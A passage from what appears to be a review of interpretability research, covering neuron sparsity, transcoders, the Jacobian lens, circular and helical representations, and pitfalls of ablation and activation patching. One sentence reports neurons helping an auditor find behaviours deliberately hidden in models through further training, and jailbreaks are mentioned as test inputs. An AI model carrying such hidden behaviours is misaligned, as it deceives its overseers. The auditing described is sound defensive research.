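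inneratom-ai then repeated the test on 23 open models with the allowed rise in loss fixed at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are sparser in proportion, but an analyst who wants to account for everything that happens on one token has about twenty times as much to explain.

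### Dictionaries that rediscover neurons

If neurons are the network's own units, a method trained without their activations might still find them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that this happens with transcoders, which learn only from an MLP layer's inputs and outputs. They compared the entries of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers those transcoders imitate. They called an entry a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron.

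In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They were active so often that they accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations. Early layers had few of them.

The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 entries per transcoder, about 9,800 recurred in the other run, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million entries, only about 22,000 recurred, and just under half were neuron features. Making the transcoder about thirty times larger therefore only slightly more than doubled the number of entries that recurred. The layer has 20,480 neuron poles, close to the number of entries that recurred in the largest transcoder.

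A transcoder has almost the same form as an MLP layer. Both take weighted sums, apply a threshold and add up fixed output vectors. A transcoder can therefore lower its error by copying the layer's neurons, which makes the match between its units and those neurons less surprising. But if rotated units could reproduce the layer's output equally well, we would not expect separate runs to converge on the original neurons.

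Many of the other entries stayed closer to their random starting directions. In one type of transcoder, the median neuron feature ended training almost perpendicular to its starting direction, while the median non-neuron feature still had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to its own. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder from the neurons' directions instead, 92% of its entries pointed roughly along a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start, and it reached the same loss faster. So two transcoders can fit a layer about equally well even when only one of them is made mostly of neuron-like entries.

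They also compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while the remaining entries alone scored about 0.05. The neuron features therefore accounted for nearly all of the agreement, although the agreement was low.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE features. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) compared neurons with random directions more directly, using small MLPs trained on artificial data with 25 clusters. Many neurons specialised in a single cluster. When the researchers replaced each neuron's weights with random vectors of the same length from the relevant subspaces, effectively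 no neuron met the same standard of specialisation. In these networks, at least, training had made the neurons more specialised than random directions.

A neuron can still have more than one meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily one can distinguish the texts that activate one unit from those that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder entries on their strongest activations, but clearly worse when the sample covered the full range of activations. For 76% of the 1,500 two-word phrases they tested, the best transcoder entry fired most strongly on the phrase itself, while almost no neuron did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, which the transcoder recombined into cleaner entries for the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure to what extent the model itself represents such entries.

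Researchers still disagree about whether MLP neurons hold superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. However, that count comes from a small model and a method designed to use as few active components as possible. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe the neuron basis as polysemantic, with each neuron contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context.

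### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Earlier researchers mostly described neurons by the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, instead look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. This is always the same vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). The neuron looks clearly polysemantic only if we judge it by its inputs alone.

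To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. The lens estimates which words a vector would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, researchers compute how a small change in the residual stream h at that layer would change the stream at the final layer, and average the result over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

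J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

This gives one matrix for each layer. Multiplying it by a neuron's output vector w, and then by the matrix W_U that the model uses to score words, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U J_ℓ w

The tokens with the highest scores serve as a description of what the neuron adds.

With this instrument, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving outputs to other layers. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

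The 1% figure covers only what a neuron adds on one occasion, so it doesn't rule out a neuron having different uses on different occasions. It also depends on treating the output as the neuron's meaning. The programmer's John and the evangelist share only a name, and whether "John" is one concept or two is the same question Cammarata faced with "do it yourself".

The J-lens has assumptions of its own. It describes every vector in terms of single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may not show up. It works poorly in roughly the first third of the layers. Because it takes an average, it can also miss effects that depend on context. If a vector raises the score of "river" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens shows nothing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy values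 at some positions can also corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and learns a weight for each group. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that produce poor readouts, which makes the lens more useful but also biases it toward readouts that people can understand.

The J-lens also assumes that a vector's effect is proportional to its size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. The J-lens would rank the words for that vector in the same order at every strength. The result shows that a direction's meaning can change with its strength, though it doesn't show that this happens with neurons, because Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way.

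The list of tokens is also a vocabulary for describing vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so an analyst can write the same vector as many different combinations of token directions. Shone and Dunlap's results are good evidence that the outputs of neurons are easy to summarise in words, but showing that neurons are easier to summarise than other directions would require applying the same lens to those directions.

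### Which text the researchers sample

A neuron can look simple because researchers didn't test it on the inputs that would reveal more complex behavior. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responded to the Goodfire work by asking which texts the researchers had used. People want to understand a model's mechanisms partly to predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where it matters most. testingthewaters suggests testing neurons on gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

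Tigges and colleagues' agents went beyond the sampled text by writing passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus. But they started from the neurons' descriptions, so they were searching for stronger examples of uses already described, which is a poor way to find a use the descriptions had missed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their strongest activations, their descriptions and their J-lens readouts. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models through further training. The auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which narrows the search considerably.

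## When an analysis shows a circle, a helix or a symbolic structure, is it in the model?

A description in terms of neurons or dictionary entries turns an activation vector into a list of amounts, one for each direction. A geometric description instead gives the shape that the vectors for related inputs form. A list of features for the days of the week might have seven entries in no particular order. A circle also shows that Tuesday is between Monday and Wednesday, and that Sunday is next to Monday.

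Researchers usually look for a circle or helix by recording activations for many related inputs, projecting them onto a few directions and fitting a curve through the points. Then they move an activation along the curve and check whether the output changes as expected. The analyst chooses the inputs, the projection and the type of curve, and any of these choices could introduce a shape that the network doesn't use.

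### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some features need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The two coordinates of a circle aren't independent. If the cosine is 1, for example, the sine must be 0.

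One search for irreducible features grouped the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. In each of these three groups, the days, months or years lay around a circle in calendar order.

They then gave larger models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. To test the circle, they trained a linear probe to map each day's activations onto a circle. They replaced one day's point on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the second day.

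A probe like this can create a circle by itself, because its training data include the correct order. Seven unrelated points span six dimensions, and a linear map from six dimensions can send them to the corners of a heptagon in any order. Engels and colleagues limited the probe to five principal components to avoid overfitting. But even with seven unrelated points, a probe with five random dimensions would on average explain 83% of the variation in the circle's coordinates. (With twelve points it would explain 45%.)

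Another experiment largely answers this objection. The researchers repeated the intervention in the plane from the dictionary groups, which they had formed without using the order of the days. A linear map of a plane can turn and stretch a ring of points but can't reorder them. At layer 8 of Mistral, intervening in this plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 on the model's scoring scale, compared with 2.58 for the probe. When the researchers reused both at layer 6, the dictionary plane gave a lead of 2.32 and the probe gave none.

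### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate shape in three language models that add numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activation vector for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. The numbers 23 and 73, for example, have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but lie on opposite sides of the circle with period 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this shape, which combines a line with four circles, a generalised helix.

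To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a prompt with a different number and patched in the fitted vector for the original number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the original answer at the best layer for each method.

| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
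| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix did better than the principal components, although principal components capture more variance than any other nine directions. This is possible because the network need not use the directions along which its activations vary most. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the fitted helix no longer affected the answer, so the nine functions can't fit just any set of vectors. The last three rows suggest that the helix also leaves out some of the structure in how the network represents numbers.

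The choice of numbers affected which waves stood out in the Fourier transform. A wave with period 2 stood out with 360 numbers but not with 361. An odd number of points can't hold a whole number of cycles of length 2, so the transform has no frequency that matches that wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this sensitivity and relied on the patching results to justify including the period-2 wave. They included a wave with period 100 partly because people count in base 10.

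A straight line also fits the numbers well, with an R² of 0.997. But when the researchers added numbers by adding their positions on this line, they got under 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%. So even a very good linear fit can be too imprecise for addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. At the last token, a helix for a + b accounts for much of the activation's effect on the answer, which is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix. But they couldn't isolate the multiplication step, which was also the weakest part of Nanda and colleagues' account. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

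### A curve that tracks line length

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it must compute how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word will fit.

The researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages form a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of its variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the count doesn't lie along a single direction. Removing these six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the position on the curve with the position for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

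The sparse dictionary describes the same count in another way. Ten of its entries are active over overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Vectors rebuilt from these ten entries follow the curve closely, with slight kinks, so an analyst can translate between the two descriptions with little error.

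The geometric description explains more simply how the model detects the end of a line. Line width has its own curve. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The weights of certain attention heads rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so the similarity approaches 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. One rotation works for every line width, whereas the dictionary description needs a separate interaction for each pair of count and width entries.

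The geometry also explains why the model has several of these heads. One head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, but others with different offsets can distinguish the two cases.

But the dictionary was more useful for finding what to study. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without it and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The dictionary also covers steps for which nobody has found a curve, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of describing one curve as many interacting pieces a "complexity tax".

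### Why circles appear so easily

Principal component analysis can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates. For example, if each recording in a set runs around a loop of time and contains one brief bump at a random moment, the similarity between two moments depends only on the gap between them. That is enough to make the principal components waves. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss such "phantom oscillations" in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on a paper by Shinn about them. They warn that the method optimises for particular statistical features, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

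A small example shows why this happens. Let each season have similarity 1 with itself, s with the two seasons next to it, and t with the opposite one:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | s | t | s |
| Summer | s | 1 | s | t |
| Autumn | t | s | 1 | s |
| Winter | s | t | s | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the matrix is circulant. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1 − t, 0, t − 1, 0), which is 1 − t times the original vector. So (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector for any s and t, and so is (0, 1, 0, −1). These two vectors are a cosine and a sine. Using them as horizontal and vertical coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

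The other eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), which disappears when the analyst subtracts the average, and the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 2s + t. The matrix entries determine only the size of each wave. With s = 0.5 and t = 0.2, the circle's two waves have eigenvalue 0.8 and the alternating wave has 0.2, so a plot of the top two components shows the circle. With s = 0.1 and t = 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.4 and 1.4, and the alternating wave comes first. The circle comes first exactly when s is greater than t, which means that neighbouring seasons are more alike than opposite ones.

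Text has this kind of symmetry. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. They studied word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from counts of nearby words. These models approximately learn the largest eigenvectors of a matrix with the entries

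log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the words' individual probabilities. If the entries for the months depend only on the time between them, this part of the matrix is circulant and the embeddings form a circle. For years, which don't loop back to the start, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found close matches in word embeddings and in large language models.

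The circle survived even when they removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and the months' relations to these words were enough to recover the order of the months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models represent objects in the night sky on a sphere.

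Even with these results, the activations are arranged in circles, and seven points placed at random around a circle would be in calendar order only once in 360 times. But the statistics of text can produce this order without any calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, yet it correctly answered only 8 of Engels and colleagues' 49 weekday questions and 10 of their 144 month questions, about as many as it would get by guessing.

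### Does the network compute with the shape?

Moving an activation from Monday's point to Thursday's shows that later layers read the day from those points. It doesn't show that they use the circle, because seven distinguishable points in any arrangement could identify the day. The circle matters only if some later step depends on the arrangement, for example by rotating it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for that step in Llama 3.1 8B. If the model adds months by rotating around a twelve-month circle, "six months after August" and "one month after January" should give the same intermediate result, since both answers are February. If it first adds ordinary numbers, the intermediate results should be 14 and 2.

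The researchers patched the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. The model usually produced the ordinary sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and never produced a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. When the researchers patched in the other direction, the result of 6 + 8 made the model answer a month question with "February". At the last token, where the model does the addition, the circle for the answer didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum.

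The model does use circles for this addition, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the computation to 28 neurons in one layer. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24% when they set these neurons to zero, but only to 86% when they kept them and removed the layer's other neurons.

This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions, which changed the month or day before the addition. The model could read "August" from a point on the circle, convert it to 8 and then add. But the studies used different models, so this explanation may not hold for Mistral.

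If a network uses a continuous curve, the points between the labelled ones should also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this further in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

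They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a separate early–late direction changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line for one of the two days. When the researchers moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The change was smoother at a late layer, but activations there affect the output more directly, so smoothness is weaker evidence about the representation.

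Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, and that these states happen to lie in a circle. They note that days are discrete, so the result may not carry over to something continuous, such as colour. They also acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand why activations are less sensitive to changes in some regions.

The line-length case gives the best evidence here that a network computes with a curve, because the researchers found the rotation in the attention heads' weights. They also used their account of the counting mechanism to construct an input that makes the model fail. Some heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in comparisons of computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text disrupted the model's line breaks. This supports the account of what these heads do, but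 it doesn't test the exact shape of the curve.

### Roles and fillers

A sum of word vectors can't represent order, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this by combining each item, or "filler", with a "role" that gives its position. The representation is then

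W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f and r are vectors for fillers and roles, W is a linear map and b is a constant vector. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other.

For example, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and use the same two vectors for the roles "first" and "second". Adding the letters gives (1, 1) for both AB and BA. With roles, AB becomes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while BA has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the matrix for BA by the vector for "first" gives (0, 1), which is B.

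McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's internal vectors and then fed the fitted vectors to the rest of the network. In one test, they trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, every network still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists correctly. Positions from the left alone worked poorly. Roles based on neighbouring letters also did worse than positions from both ends, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 roles for positions from both ends, so the number of adjustable values doesn't explain why the latter worked.

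They report similar structure in seven large language models. They also edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. The formula worked for combinations of word and role that were not used to fit it, which a separate vector for every combination wouldn't explain.

The analyst still chooses which roles to try. Positions counted from both ends include all the information in positions counted from the left, so they would also fit a network that uses only positions from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are testing whether some role–filler structure fits, not identifying which one the network uses. They also don't claim that networks calculate tensor products.

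If this proposal is right, it would help explain why other methods succeed. Each combination of filler and role adds a fixed vector to the total, so a sparse dictionary can include an entry for it. Recovering a filler from its role is a linear operation when the role vectors are linearly independent, so linear probes can work. Replacing one filler with another in the same role always changes the total by the same vector, so analogies by vector arithmetic can work.

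The dictionary description can be much longer, however. For 300 nouns in five positions, it would need 1,500 entries, while the role–filler description needs 305 vectors and one rule for combining them. But a dictionary and linear probes could also work on 1,500 unrelated vectors, so their success doesn't show that a network has roles and fillers.

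## Can ablation and patching show that a description is the right one?

The best evidence that networks use circles, helices and role–filler structures came from interventions. An intervention is stronger evidence than a good fit, because an activation can carry information that the network never uses. But the analyst still has to choose a basis. Every intervention needs a unit to change, a replacement value, inputs to compare and a measure of the effect, and each choice can affect which part of the network looks important.

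### The unit

Ablating the first coordinate of a vector is a different experiment if the basis is rotated, and the size of the ablated unit matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two unit sizes in five language models on six tasks. For each example, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of units that seemed to matter most. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

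The task's circuit typically covered 89% of the units that mattered for a single example when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 4% when they were neurons. However, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With neurons, a task's own circuit mattered far more than the others. A researcher who studies heads and blocks would therefore find general-purpose machinery, while one who studies neurons would find machinery that is specific to each task and varies from example to example. Both could be right, since they describe the model at different levels of detail.

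The circuit also depended on the method used to rank the units. Li and Subramani used two fast approximations to patching. On a scale where 1 means identical circuits, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

### The inputs and the metric

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) used this circuit and several others to test how much the details of patching matter. They corrupted a prompt, restored one component's original value and measured how far the right answer recovered.

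With the second "John" corrupted, patching found at most one of the three name movers. With the first two names corrupted instead, almost every version of patching found all three. Changing the second "John" alters which name is repeated, while changing the first two names alters the names themselves, so patching traces different information in each case.

The kind of corruption mattered too. For facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, earlier researchers had added random noise to the subject's word vectors and found a clear peak in the early and middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak was two to five times higher with noise than when they swapped in another landmark. Noise also disturbed the name movers, which normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name but split it almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21, with noise.

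The choice of metric can hide a component. One head in the circuit works against the right answer, so restoring it should make that answer less likely. But after a name swap, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, which leaves little room to fall, so the head went undetected when probability was the metric. Zhang and Nanda found it by comparing the raw scores of the two names. They recommend swapping words and measuring score differences, but an analyst still has to decide which words to swap.

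### What replaces an ablated value

Ablation replaces a component's value with zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resample ablation). The table shows three components whose later steps give the same output on every input.

| Component's value h | Later step | Normal output | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | h | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
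| 1 or −1 equally often | h² | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or −1 equally often, always equal to another component s | h × s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or −1 |

The output gets no information about the input from any of these three components, yet zero ablation makes them all look important. Mean ablation changes the output for two of them, because it sets them to 0, a value they never take. Resampling changes only the last output, where the new value of h can be inconsistent with s.

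Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". They propose replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. Any constant removes all the information about the input, so they attribute any extra damage from another method to spoofing. On the task with Mary and John, their method's damage for the median component was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. Much of the damage that the usual methods measure may therefore come from the replacement. Their method can miss part of a component's role, however, because it may leave in place a constant contribution that later layers need.

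The choice of ablation method doesn't always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation, although *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required a larger circuit to maintain performance.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate for the loss. Suppose one head adds 3 to the right answer's score, and a backup head adds 2 only when the first head is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 1, which is the head's contribution minus the backup head's compensation.

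In self-repair, other components compensate when one is ablated, as the backup heads do in the circuit for the task with Mary and John. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies between inputs, so an analyst can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount. They also give an example from neuroscience of how a sudden intervention can make a brain region seem more important than it is. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing immediately because it also disturbs the circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song.

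### The subspace illusion

Heads and neurons are part of the network's architecture, but researchers also patch along directions they have trained. In distributed alignment search (DAS), an optimiser adjusts a direction until patching along it has the effect a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can produce a direction that controls the output when patched, even though the network does not otherwise use it.

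Suppose the activation vector is (x, 0), where x is 1 or −1, and the output is the second coordinate. The output is always 0, so the network ignores x. Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) replaces a component of −0.71 with one of 0.71. This adds 1.41 times the direction, or (1, 1), to (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Patching the other way gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. Each time, the output matches the x of the input that supplied the patch, as if the network had stored x on the diagonal and read it from there.

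Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output, because the first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but never varies. Patching along the diagonal does change the output, because it turns variation in the first coordinate into a change in the second. Patching the whole vector has no effect on the output either, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both give 0.

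Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, in an MLP layer between the heads that detect the repeated name and the name-mover heads. They trained a direction in that layer to carry the position of the names. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's average preference for the right name. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%.

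Directions like this are easy to find. The layer's output weights map 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if the direction reflects something the layer learned.

DAS can also find directions that the network does use. Makelov and colleagues trained one in the residual stream that had an effect of 140.7%. An effect of 100% would cancel the model's preference for the right name, so this patch made the model favour the wrong name on average, though less strongly than it had favoured the right one. When they removed the part of the direction that the name movers ignore, it kept most of its effect (127.5%).

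### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which some of them developed. They consider such effects ordinary facts about the geometry of a network's representations. They also question the evidence from GPT-2, where patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. However, a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference for that name without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the task, so a component that accounts for half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

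Wu and colleagues' most interesting objection concerns a network from Makelov and colleagues' original paper. Its activation vector is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as genuinely carrying x and the diagonal of the first two as illusory. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5) along the third coordinate and (3, 2, 1) along the diagonal, and both produce an output of 5.

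Wu and colleagues then applied Makelov and colleagues' test to the third coordinate. After they removed the part of this direction that the output weights ignore, the patch raised the output only to 1.8, so the supposedly genuine direction failed. This result depends on leaving the remaining part at its shorter length. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but rescaling what remains of the diagonal also gives 5. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

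We should expect this from a linear layer, which has no privileged basis. If an analyst rotates the axes so that one lies along the diagonal, the activation on that axis is 0.71x and its output weight is 1.41, which multiply to x. The contributions of the other two axes cancel, so in these coordinates the diagonal carries x to the output.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument for real models relies on the boundaries between components, because a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP layer's activations with the residual stream. They argue against such mixing because attention heads and MLP layers seem to have different functions. That is a good reason to keep them separate, but calling the result an "illusion" then also depends on a choice of units.

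### Activations that never occur normally

The patched vector (0, 1) in the two-number example never occurs when the network runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce such vectors. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, some patched vectors will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched axes. The basis therefore also affects whether patching produces activations outside the normal range.

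Moving activations outside their normal range is often harmless, such as when the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a unit that is normally inactive. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for every normal input. The researchers take a vector from class B, (0, 0, 1, 0), and add the average difference between classes A and B, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). On the result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit outputs 0.5, and the network's answer changes from B to A. The intervention works entirely through a unit that plays no part in recognising real examples of A.

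Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways like this in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they would know when an intervention used one. On a task where the models choose between "he" and "she", DAS relied heavily on the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, they accounted for 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On a grammar task, the share ranged from almost none to 76%.

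On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from normal ones did worse than chance at spotting successes that used a planted pathway, because the activations in those cases tended to be closer to normal than those in genuine successes. A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen held each neuron there within its normal range and measured how much of the effect remained.

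In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their range. This is reassuring, but the check works well only when individual neurons leave their range. When planted pathways drove neurons out of range, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes, but it caught at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also found possible naturally occurring cases in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on the grammar task relied on neurons outside their range.

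### Which of the twelve neurons matter?

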